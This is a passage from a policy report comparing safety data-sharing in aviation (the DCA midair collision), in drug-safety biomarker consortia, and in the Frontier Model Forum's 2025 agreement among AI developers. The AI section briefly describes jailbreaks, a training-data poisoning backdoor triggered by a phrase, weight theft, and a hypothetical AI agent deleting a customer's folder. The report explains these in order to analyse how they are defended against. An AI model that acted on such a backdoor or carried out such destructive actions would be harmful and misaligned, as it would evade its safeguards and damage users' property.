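PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its figures every month, although new data took three to six months to appear. The airline had no access to the radar-based encounter data, and its own review found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based at the airport, and only one, who had flown in the area for the military, knew the helicopter routes and their altitudes in detail.

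The Army didn't belong to ASIAS, and it didn't analyse flight data from its helicopters to look for unsafe flying. Defense Department policy required a programme for this, but an Army official testified that it had no funding. With such a programme, the Army would probably have discovered how often helicopters flew too high. On the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at least once in the 13 months the NTSB examined. The Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport, apparently because Army pilots hardly used it.

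The FAA's air traffic arm, which runs the control towers, held the radar data, its controllers' reports and some of the airlines' information, so it can't blame a lack of access. Its risk-detection system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for staff to review. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close" with which to compare airports or track trends. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials admitted that they had missed the signs.

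Some people at the airport had known about the danger for years. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of tower controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and later repeated the proposal. Members recalled hearing little about why their superiors didn't adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, saying its charting rules reserved the term for ground movements.

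Better pooled data would not necessarily have prevented the collision. Controllers had identified where the danger was and a workable remedy without it, but they had no authority to carry out that remedy. The NTSB's finding of probable cause also emphasizes inaction. The causes it lists include the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review its routes and available data or to act on recommendations, and excessive reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. It lists the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor.

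Airline confidentiality doesn't explain the failure either, because the most revealing data came from radar that the FAA controlled, and the agency didn't need any airline's permission to count encounters. Confidentiality may have made it harder for outsiders to notice that the agency wasn't counting them.

Sharing can still help if it reaches someone able to respond. Most helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, but one that learned of this changed its procedures. The FAA has also acted on data when it treated a hazard as urgent. In February 2025 it began searching for similar hotspots nationwide. One focus was the area near Los Angeles where traffic from Van Nuys Airport conflicted with landings at Burbank. The FAA lowered the Van Nuys traffic pattern by 200 feet and, after preliminary data showed fewer collision alerts at Burbank, made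 the change permanent in January 2026.

### Recommendations and changes since

The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations in March 2025 and 50 more with its final report. Three of the 33 addressed to the FAA concern data directly. In its letter to the agency, the NTSB (2026) asked it to:

- define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen;
- notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a climb-or-descend alert while the data are still useful;
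- work with outside organisations on safety management and data sharing at every control tower and other air traffic facility, guided by a new audit from the inspector general.

A public database would break with ASIAS's confidential model. It is possible here because radar can detect the encounters without a pilot's report or an airline's flight data. The NTSB also told the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data and to find out why its pilots rarely file reports.

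Within two days of the crash, the FAA restricted helicopters over that part of the river, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It cut the airport's arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then let them rise to 30. The FAA (2026) also reports that it went further than the NTSB asked by suspending visual separation between airplanes and helicopters near busy airports nationwide. Controllers there must now use radar to keep the aircraft set distances apart.

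The FAA is taking longer to reform how it handles warnings. Its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* (2026) lists a new Safety Integration Office and an agency-wide risk management programme, both part of a plan launched in December 2025. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a Senate committee on 19 May 2026 that the agency had made progress on 19 of 35 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026). He also described work to improve data sharing within the FAA, but it is unclear how much airlines, the Army and other helicopter operators will learn.

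AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the NTSB would accept the FAA's approach to many of the recommendations. The Air Current found that in some of its formal replies, the FAA neither committed to the specific action recommended nor gave a timetable. One of these replies concerned whether helicopters and airplanes should share a radio frequency, which would let their crews hear one another.

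Congress could make the changes compulsory. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), drafted in February, has sections on close encounters and on notifying the parties involved. The NTSB objected that the bill would not fully implement its recommendations. AeroCorner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (2026) reported that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to congressional leaders on 27 July 2026 to demand action on all 50 recommendations. Lawmakers had just left for their August recess without agreeing on a final bill.

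## Pharmaceuticals since 2006: safety biomarkers tested and qualified jointly

Airlines pool records of what happened on their flights. A drug company's nearest equivalent is its archive of toxicity studies, which would show rivals what compounds it has been working on. When drug companies set up a safety consortium in 2006, they started with the tests they use to detect harm, which are less revealing.

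Many of these tests measure a safety biomarker, a substance or sign that shows a drug is harming an organ. A company can use any test in its own laboratory, but a regulator may give the result little weight. The companies therefore wanted qualification, a regulator's formal acceptance of a biomarker for a stated use in drug development. Within about two years they persuaded regulators to accept seven urine tests for kidney damage in rats. Getting a similar panel accepted for human volunteers took another ten years.

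### Why rivals share the tests

Drug companies make their money from compounds that competitors can't copy. A kidney test earns them little by itself and does little to support a drug application until regulators trust it. Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), a release from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the agency had limited use for companies' own safety tests because no independent party had validated them.

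Suppose a company tells the FDA that the standard blood test suggests kidney damage but its own new test shows none. The agency can't tell whether the new test is more accurate or just more convenient for the company. If five rivals have tried the new test on their own compounds and it identified the harmful ones, the agency has much more reason to trust the result. Joseph Menetski, who led a similar project called the Biomarkers Consortium, told Borfitz (2019) that the FDA makes better decisions when five companies bring it the same biomarker than when they bring five different ones.

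Cost and patents also give companies reasons to work together. According to *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, an early overview of the 2006 project, qualification requires data on many compounds, which one company can't easily pay for, and many different companies hold the patents on safety biomarkers.

These incentives differ from those in the earlier example of six AI firms, where a firm that kept its flaws secret still learned about everyone else's. A drug company that wants regulators to accept its own test needs other companies' data, so it has to show those companies the test. But companies that contribute nothing can still free ride. *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis* explains that once a regulator has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it for the accepted purpose with any candidate drug.

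The industry calls this shared ground "pre-competitive". Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, say the term usually means early research into tools or data that are not specific to one product and benefit the whole industry. They also warn that it has no standing in US antitrust law. They found no statute, court or agency that had defined it. A statute on cooperative research spares firms some penalties if they give public notice of a joint project, but there is no general safe harbour. Companies and health agencies increasingly behaved as if there were one. This mistake could encourage early collaborations that harm competition and discourage later ones that would help it.

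### The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) began in March 2006 under the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a year-old non-profit in Tucson, Arizona. C-Path's founding partners were the FDA, the University of Arizona and SRI International, a research organisation. It had raised more than $11 million from Arizona's state and local governments, foundations and other donors.

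Eight drug companies joined at the start: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. SRI also took part. When the kidney results came out, Critical Path Institute's *C-Path Leads Novel Transatlantic Drug Safety Effort* reported that the sixteen largest drug companies were members and that more than 200 scientists were involved, including those from non-profits and regulators. The scientists worked in groups on particular kinds of harm, such as kidney or liver damage.

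According to the founding plan, each company would disclose the details of its tests, and another member would try to reproduce the results. C-Path would then collect and summarise the findings for the FDA. *Legal Considerations, Challenges and Solutions for Data Collaboration in the Pre-Competitive Setting* (Dayanim, Liwski and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides for a legal conference, describes C-Path as a "trusted, neutral third party", the role MITRE has in aviation.

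Under the consortium's terms, a company may patent a testing method that comes out of the collaboration but must let the other members, including its rivals, use it, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. The company may still be able to charge non-members, which would give them a reason to join.

The FDA advised PSTC without being a member. European regulators also sent advisers, and Japan's regulator attended some of the meetings on the kidney data. The FDA's role was unusual because it had helped found C-Path, advised the companies on their research, and contributed some of the rat data from its own laboratories, and it then judged the result.

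### Why blood tests detect kidney damage late

The kidney cleans blood in roughly two steps. Tiny filters called glomeruli let water and small molecules through, and then tubules take back what the body needs and leave the rest to become urine. A filter and its tubule make up a nephron. The standard blood tests measure creatinine and urea (measured as blood urea nitrogen, or BUN), two waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

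The trouble is that kidneys have a lot of spare capacity. Suppose a drug destroys 40% of a patient's nephrons and the others work harder, so that total filtration falls by only 10%. In a steady state, the creatinine level is roughly proportional to

1 / filtration rate,

so it rises by about 11% (1/0.9), which a doctor could easily mistake for normal variation. *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment* says creatinine tends to stay relatively normal until about half of the nephrons are gone. *Mapping Adverse Outcome Pathways for Kidney Injury* gives an even higher figure: 70–80% of the kidney's epithelial tissue must be lost before creatinine and BUN change significantly. Creatinine can also rise without any kidney damage, for example when someone is severely dehydrated.

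PSTC looked for substances in urine that would reveal the injury more directly. It considered 22 and submitted seven to the regulators. Two of them, total protein and albumin, the most common protein in blood plasma, rise in urine when damaged filters let protein leak through. Cystatin C and β2-microglobulin are small proteins that pass through healthy filters, but the tubules normally reabsorb them, so finding them in urine suggests that the tubules are failing or overloaded. The kidney produces kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1) and clusterin in response to injury. The level of trefoil factor-3, by contrast, falls after an injury.

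### Testing the urine markers in rats

Merck and Novartis had identified and tested the new biomarkers before sharing their findings with the other members, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. They gave rats a drug known to damage kidneys, collected blood and urine, and then examined the kidneys under a microscope. In one study, Merck gave groups of rats daily doses of 0, 20, 80 or 240 mg per kilogram of body weight of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. Merck ended the study for the highest-dose group on day 12 instead of day 15 because the rats were so ill.

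Pathologists scored each kidney from 0 (no visible damage) to 5, using terms that the companies had agreed on. The companies treated these scores as the truth when judging both the new urine tests and the old blood tests. The FDA team's *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) lists what each laboratory tested.

| Laboratory | Drugs that harm kidneys | Harmless comparison drugs | New markers measured |
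|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | 8 | 2 | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin |
| Merck | 11 | 9 | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 |
| FDA | 4 | 0 | KIM-1 |

The companies compared the tests by sensitivity, the share of damaged animals that test positive, and specificity, the share of undamaged animals that test negative. Lowering the cut-off for a positive result detects more damage but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

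The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen damaged rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen undamaged one. For example, three damaged rats might have KIM-1 readings of 9, 6 and 3, and three undamaged rats readings of 4, 2 and 1. The damaged rat has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Novartis found this for KIM-1. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the company's main figures in its *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009).

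| Test | AUC for tubule damage | AUC for filter damage |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (blood) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| BUN (blood) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | |
| Total protein | | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | | 0.90 |

Creatinine was barely better than chance at detecting filter damage. The evidence on tubules is stronger because it comes from 135 rats with tubule damage, while only 41 had filter damage. False alarms also matter more when damage is rare. At a specificity of 95%, about 35 of the 698 rats without filter damage would test positive, nearly as many as the 41 that had it. At 99%, a threshold that Novartis also reported for these tests, there would be about 7 false alarms.

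No single marker was best at everything. KIM-1 did worse than BUN at detecting filter damage, and cystatin C did worse than both blood tests when Novartis counted every kind of change in the tubules. Even KIM-1 and clusterin had only a slight advantage on that broad measure, but they did much better when the analysis was limited to serious damage such as dying cells. Trefoil factor-3 never clearly beat the blood tests, although statistical tests indicated that it added information to them.

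There was also some evidence that KIM-1 reveals damage early. In an FDA study of the cancer drug cisplatin, it identified injured rats better than either blood test at 8, 24, 48 and 72 hours.

### Checks by rivals and by regulators

The original plan was for competitors to test one another's methods, but in the kidney submission they did so only to a limited extent. Of the seven markers, only KIM-1 had results from more than one laboratory, and only two harmful drugs, cisplatin and gentamicin, had been tested in all three.

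Even for KIM-1, the replication was incomplete. According to the minutes of a July 2007 meeting, there was a "remarkable similarity" between Merck's results and Novartis's. But the two companies never measured portions of the same urine samples, which would have shown directly whether their tests agreed. They also relied on the same academic source. A Boston hospital ran Merck's KIM-1 tests, and one of its researchers supplied the antibodies for Novartis's. If those antibodies had a flaw, both companies could have got the same wrong answer.

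The regulators' check was more demanding. PSTC first submitted its data in June 2007 and made eight more submissions to the FDA by November, many of them to answer reviewers' questions. The regulators received results for individual rats, not just averages. In October Merck sent corrections to its summary and animal data, and two weeks later it discussed discrepancies with the FDA team, which had done its own analysis. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA sees only trends that the airlines present to it.

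The biggest dispute was over whether to count rats that had received a harmful drug and had high urine readings, but in which the pathologist had found no damage. PSTC preferred to leave them out. It argued that the marker might be detecting damage before it became visible, or that the damage might be somewhere else, since the pathologist had looked at only one slice of one kidney. The FDA's team replied that no one had shown this, and treated the high readings as false alarms.

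The choice can greatly affect the AUC. In the example of six rats, suppose the undamaged one with a reading of 4 had received the drug. Leaving it out removes the only pair that the test got wrong and raises the AUC from 0.89 to a perfect 1. The companies' explanation could be correct, but the same explanation could be given for a test that gave too many positive results. The published comparison above includes undamaged rats that received the drug.

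The FDA's reviewers also worried about bias. The pathologists had known which rats received high doses, as is normal in drug safety studies, and might unconsciously have looked harder for damage in them, which could make a biomarker look more accurate than it was. The FDA proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and score each other's. PSTC chose instead to have an outside pathologist re-read 115 slides from Merck and 141 from Novartis. The pathologist worked for SRI International, which was independent of both companies but had helped found C-Path and belonged to the consortium. The FDA's team still considered blinded scoring critical for future studies.

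Some of the problems were more technical. The KIM-1 test's results varied by 19% to 48% at the lowest level it could measure, and many samples were at that level. Clusterin measurements depended on how much the laboratory diluted the urine. The test recovered 101% of the expected amount at one dilution and only 56% at another. A rival repeating the same procedure could easily have missed this, because it would probably have diluted its samples the same way.

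Neither kind of check could reveal studies that the companies hadn't submitted. The EMA noted that the companies had often collected the data retrospectively, which makes it possible to pick the studies that turned out well. There is no sign that they did so.

### From rats in 2008 to volunteers in 2018

The regulators accepted all seven markers despite these problems. The European Medicines Agency's committee adopted its position in April 2008, and the agency's *Final Report on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2008) went out for consultation the following month. Both agencies published fuller conclusions in January 2009.

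The FDA and EMA accepted the markers only for voluntary use in detecting sudden drug-induced kidney injury in rats, alongside the standard blood tests and tissue examination. This limited the harm a poor marker could do, since a company would still look at the kidneys. For human trials, the FDA would decide case by case, and it said companies should not yet use the markers as the main test of kidney injury or as the basis for stopping a dose. The EMA considered the evidence too weak for routine monitoring in people because PSTC had not shown how closely the markers followed the damage as it developed and healed. Only two of the rat studies had looked at recovery.

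At the time of the 2008 decision, PSTC's members were already halfway through developing a protocol for a human trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Nephrotoxicity Biomarker Prepares For Clinic After FDA Blesses Animal Test*. Progress was slow. Six years later, the *Letter of support for PSTC translational drug induced kidney injury DIKI biomarkers* (2014) discussed two other urine markers, osteopontin and NGAL, and said no one had yet established that either reliably detected kidney damage earlier than standard methods.

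In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel for healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* lists its six markers: clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, NAG, NGAL and osteopontin. The first three were among the seven that the agency had accepted for rats. The panel combines its markers into one measure, which may be why osteopontin and NGAL could be useful in it even though they are not reliable individually.

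The 2018 decision covers a small part of drug testing. Patients in later trials may already have kidney disease or be taking other drugs that affect their kidneys, so a high reading is harder to interpret. The same article expresses hope that companies will eventually be able to use the panel in phases 2 and 3.

The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, another scientific non-profit, also worked on safety biomarkers. In 2010 it won acceptance from both regulators for urine markers of kidney damage in animals. Such markers have since become routine in drug safety testing, according to the institute's own account, *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*.

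### The Biomarkers Consortium

The Biomarkers Consortium, which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) manages, helped produce the 2018 panel. FNIH raises money and runs partnerships to support the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The consortium formed in 2006, the same year as PSTC (Menetski, 2019). FNIH's *Founding Partners* lists the consortium's founders as FNIH, the NIH, the FDA and the drug industry's trade association.

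Its scope is wider than PSTC's. Besides safety biomarkers, it studies ones that show whether a patient has a disease or whether a treatment is working. Nearly 60 private organisations belonged to it in 2019. They share control of it with others. Menetski told Borfitz that FDA leaders made up almost a third of the executive committee, and undated slides by Wholley show that the committee also included the NIH, several drug companies and a representative of patients and the public.

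Steering committees for areas such as cancer and neuroscience sit below the executive committee, and the teams that carry out individual projects sit below them. A proposal goes first to a steering committee, whose members come from universities, government, industry and non-profits. If the committee likes the concept, the team writes a full plan, which the executive committee must approve before work can start.

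The rules for these plans are in FNIH Biomarkers Consortium's *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* (2020). They show in some detail how competitors can work together without giving up all their secrets:

- Members of a project team must disclose any relevant patents before the plan goes to the executive committee. Otherwise a company could steer its rivals towards a test it owned and demand payment afterwards.
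- Companies keep ownership of the data they bring. They license the data to the rest of the team without charge, but only for research within the project.
- If a company invents something during the project, it may patent it. It must then give its team-mates a free licence and allow others to use the invention for research.
- The foundation's lawyers check the agreement for antitrust problems before the companies sign it. Where a project uses existing data from several companies, the team combines the data as far as antitrust guidelines require and should remove the companies' names.

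The duty to publish is limited. Each plan must specify which results will become public, when and how, but it needs a publication plan only "if appropriate", and teams may protect confidential data. The duty to share within a team is firmer. A company that analyses the project's pooled data using its own methods must show the team both the methods and the results within an agreed time.

Like PSTC, the consortium gives the regulator influence long before a biomarker comes up for qualification. Companies can find out early what evidence the FDA will want, which presumably saves them from some useless studies. It also means the agency may later judge research that its own officials helped choose.

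### eTOX and the old toxicology reports

The eTOX project, which began in January 2010 with European Union and industry backing, went further and pooled the toxicity studies themselves. It aimed to use them to build software that would predict whether a new compound was toxic. Companies rarely publish these studies, particularly when a drug fails, because the results could reveal the chemistry of related compounds they still hope to sell.

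The companies sent their data to an "honest broker", the British non-profit Lhasa Limited. By April 2014, thirteen of them had contributed data from 3,970 reports, and the database covered 1,214 drugs and drug candidates (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014, *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*).

Each company decided how secret its own data were, and the project put them into four classes:

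| Class | Who could see the data |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Non-confidential | All participants in the project |
| Confidential | The company and Lhasa; a software developer could use the data only under a secrecy agreement with the company |
| In-house | The company alone |

For some compounds, companies shared the study results but kept the chemical structure secret. A rival could then learn that an unnamed compound had damaged rats' livers at a certain dose, but not whether its own drug resembled that compound, which made the warning much less useful. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* adds that some companies required internal approval for every report, even if they had already shared the structure.

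The reports were hard to combine because most were on paper or in scanned files, and companies used different words for the same organ or injury. Staff had to copy out the findings by hand and match them to a common vocabulary. In the April 2014 version, they had matched 98% of the terms for organs but only 67% of those for tissue damage.

Several companies were already using the eTOX database to compare new drug candidates with older compounds. *eTRANSAFE*, an account of its successor project, treats eTOX as proof that companies can share old toxicology data. But participants decided what to submit, and no one can tell from the database how many embarrassing studies they withheld.

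### How few biomarkers have qualified

The kidney markers remain one of the few successes. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports, from the FDA's public database, that the agency had accepted 61 projects into its biomarker qualification programme by July 2025. Only eight had ended in qualification, four of them for safety biomarkers, and the most recent was in 2018. Seven of the eight came before December 2016, when Congress created the current process to make qualification more structured and transparent.

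The count of eight refers to projects, and one project can include several markers, as the six-marker kidney panel does. Recent projects have also had little time to finish. Even so, 30 of the 61 had not passed the first stage, in which the applicant sends a letter of intent.

| Stage | Median time | Projects with data |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 6 months (target: 3) | 43 |
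| Applicant prepares a detailed plan | 32 months | 16 |
| FDA reviews the plan | 14 months (7 over target) | 13 |

These medians add up to 52 months. The sum is only a rough guide because the medians come from different sets of projects, but an applicant could spend more than four years before it can start assembling its final evidence. Reviews of letters of intent have also become slower. The median review took 5.1 months for letters submitted before the FDA issued its final guidance in November 2020 and 13.4 months for the twelve submitted since.

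Collins and colleagues put much of the blame on the programme's lack of dedicated funding and on unclear opportunities for applicants to get advice during the process. They work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants a better route for biomarkers that show whether treatments work. None of those intended to stand in for a clinical outcome has qualified. Their figures show that the longest delay occurs while applicants prepare their plans. More advice from the FDA might shorten this delay, but applicants probably spend some of that time finding money and persuading companies to contribute data.

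The FDA's 2009 review of the kidney markers called for qualification in steps, starting with a restricted use and widening it as more data arrived. The reviewers had reason to be careful, because they had found unblinded pathology and unreliable measurements in a submission from two of the world's largest drug companies. This partly justifies going slowly, but it doesn't explain why it should take a year to answer a letter of intent.

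Europe's record looks similar. Between 2008 and 2020 the EMA handled 77 biomarker procedures, and nine produced a formal opinion qualifying a biomarker, according to *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*. Many of the others were only requests for advice, so they don't count as failures. Three of the nine opinions went to Bristol-Myers Squibb for biomarkers to help choose patients for trials of a single Alzheimer's drug.

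Companies can also bypass the qualification programme by asking the FDA to accept a biomarker as part of the application for a particular drug. Collins and colleagues say this is the more common route. It suits a company that needs an answer for its own product and doesn't want to spend years on work that also helps its competitors. But acceptance in one application doesn't automatically extend to another company's drug, so the second company may have to make the case again.

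Collins and colleagues suggest making the shared route more attractive by funding its reviewers with some of the fees drug companies already pay the FDA, and by setting deadlines for meetings and feedback.

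## AI, 2023 to March 2025: the Frontier Model Forum and its agreement

When four AI developers founded the Forum in July 2023, no US agency licensed AI models the way the FAA certifies pilots or the FDA approves drugs. Airlines had shared flight data partly to avoid penalties, and drug companies had shared tests to win a regulator's acceptance. AI developers had neither reason to share, but they had made a loosely worded promise to the White House. They needed another 20 months to agree on what they could tell one another.

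### From a White House promise to a trade body

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet, the companies committed to sharing information on AI risks with one another, governments, civil society and universities.

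OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full wording, which is weaker. The firms would "work toward" information sharing, and they promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common safety standards. This forum "can" help them share information on advances in capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. A firm could therefore arguably keep its promise by joining a forum whose members shared no information. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), adds that any sharing must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts.

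The four founders launched the Forum on 26 July, five days after the White House event. AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) described it as a follow-up to that meeting. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. The founders said they would follow responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

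Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because the government couldn't enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions, and noted that Meta and Elon Musk were missing. Airlines also join ASIAS voluntarily, so the lack of fines doesn't by itself make the Forum symbolic. But a regulator can ground airlines whether or not they share data, and AI developers had no equivalent regulator.

### Money, board and members

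The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum says it doesn't. It does advise officials, and its *Publications* page lists three formal comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2025.

The Forum was small in its first tax year, July 2023 to June 2024. Its tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows that it collected $2 million in membership dues and spent about $1.03 million, nearly a fifth of it on legal fees. It hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million for the next fiscal year. Both totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per firm, with four members in the first year and six in the second, but this is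 only a guess.

Each voting member appoints one director. The annual report lists six directors, all employees of member firms, and most have jobs in policy, public affairs or AI governance. The founders had promised an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months of the launch. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still said on its website that such a board, with members from universities and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence. The Biomarkers Consortium, by contrast, has regulators and a patient representative on its executive committee.

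The Frontier Model Forum asks applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also:

- publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's deployment;
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders.

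The requirements for applicants include promising to attend workshops and help fund the Forum, but the published criteria do not require an applicant to share information about its models or to show that a review has ever delayed anything.

The Forum has loosened its definition of a frontier model since 2023. The term originally meant a model more capable than the most advanced existing models. It now means a model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on a test, and the best one that has been widely deployed for at least a year scores 62. A newcomer's model that scores 70 would qualify under the current definition but not the original one. The change allows the Forum to include developers somewhat behind the leaders, whose models may have many of the same flaws as the leaders' models.

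Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said both firms had shown that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards. Its members then included every company from the first White House event except Inflection.

### Why the agreement took 20 months

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. Part of the delay was the time it took to set up an organisation. The Forum reports that it then spent about a year working with the firms' technical experts and lawyers to define what the firms could share and to establish "necessary legal protections".

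The members needed lawyers because sharing safety information raises questions about who may see it and how they may use it. If one member tells the others about a jailbreak that works on its newest model, a rival's sales team might mention it to a customer choosing between the two companies, or the rival's engineers might study it to learn how the first company's filters work. A firm that doesn't know whether these uses are allowed, or how many people may see the jailbreak, has good reason to keep it to itself. The lawyers also had to consider antitrust law.

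Twenty months was quick compared with the more than six years the FAA took to protect flight data from disclosure after Congress authorised it to do so, but AI models change much faster than airliners.

Before the agreement was ready, the Forum tried out briefings to give researchers at other member firms the main lessons from material that a member was publishing itself. One set covered several jailbreaks described by Anthropic, and another covered OpenAI's threat intelligence reports on people who misuse its models.

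This was a cautious way to begin, because a firm gives up little by explaining a discovery that it has decided to make public. Firms could use the briefings to test communication between their researchers without testing whether rivals would keep a secret. The briefings' value probably depended on timing. If other firms heard about a jailbreak a week before publication, they could use that time to protect their models before attackers read about it, whereas a later briefing would give them only a clearer explanation. The Forum calls the process "responsible notification", which suggests advance warning, but it gives no dates.

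A private channel should be more useful for discoveries that a firm would not publish. The firm's lawyers and press officers may let researchers tell five rivals about an embarrassing weakness even when they would forbid describing it on the company's website.

### The three categories

The 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Besides jailbreaks, the Forum mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model. For example, a developer might find 300 web pages with hidden text designed to teach a model to drop its safeguards whenever it reads a certain phrase. Its rivals probably collect training data from many of the same websites. If the developer sends them the pages' addresses, they can find and remove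 the text from their own data before training their next models.

Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. For example, someone might use a stolen staff password to try to copy a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. With the weights, the thief could run the model without any of the developer's controls. The developer could tell the other members which internet addresses the intruder used. One of them might then search its logs and find that the same intruder had visited two weeks earlier.

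This definition may exclude some kinds of misuse. For example, a gang that writes fraudulent emails through an ordinary paid account hasn't broken into the model, and perhaps hasn't manipulated it. OpenAI's reports, the subject of one of the trial briefings, include misuse of this kind. But the Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what firms may share, so members might interpret the category broadly.

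The Forum's examples of capabilities of concern are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and "model autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. A developer might detect such a capability with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virology lab work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the test with money from a research fund that the Forum's founders helped finance. If an unreleased model did much better on the test than earlier models, its developer could warn the other members, who could then test their own models and strengthen their filters before release.

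### What the scope leaves out

The firms promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information on "trust and safety risks", a broad term that can include fraud, harassment and harm to children. The 2025 agreement is much narrower. The Forum says it is meant to manage key risks to national security and public safety, so most everyday harms fall outside it. One example is a chatbot persuading a teenager to stop taking medication. Nobody has attacked the model and the harm isn't large-scale, but other companies' chatbots might well do the same thing.

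Most near misses in ordinary use are also hard to classify. If an AI agent deletes the wrong folder on a customer's computer and the customer restores it from a backup, the developer could call this a flaw that compromises the model's "intended functionality". But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve someone trying to get past a model's safeguards, and nobody was doing that here. The people running an aviation scheme would want the equivalent report because it describes an ordinary flight that nearly went wrong.

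The agreement also covers only dangers "unique to frontier AI". A flaw in a company's email software doesn't qualify, even if an attacker could use it to reach the company's models. This omission probably matters less, because ISACs and similar bodies already handle ordinary security threats.

None of the three categories covers plans for future models. A firm doesn't tell its rivals how large its next training run will be or when it expects to release the resulting model. Sharing such plans would help rivals compete and could raise antitrust problems. The drawback is that members hear about a dangerous capability only after one of them has built it.

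### Warning rivals about a dangerous capability

The third category is the most awkward to share because when a developer warns that a model can do something dangerous, rivals also learn that the capability is possible. The Forum's announcement even refers to "capability advances" as well as "capabilities of concern".

Suppose one member discovers that a new training method has made its model very good at breaking into computer networks. The same skill makes the model better at writing and repairing software, which customers will pay for. A second firm has been considering a similar method, which would cost $200 million and bring in $500 million if it worked. The second firm puts the chance of success at 30%, which makes the expected return $150 million, so it doesn't go ahead. After the first firm warns it about the method, it raises its estimate to 90%. The expected return is now $450 million,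 more than twice the cost.

The warning has helped the second firm prepare for a dangerous model, but it has also given the firm a reason to build one.

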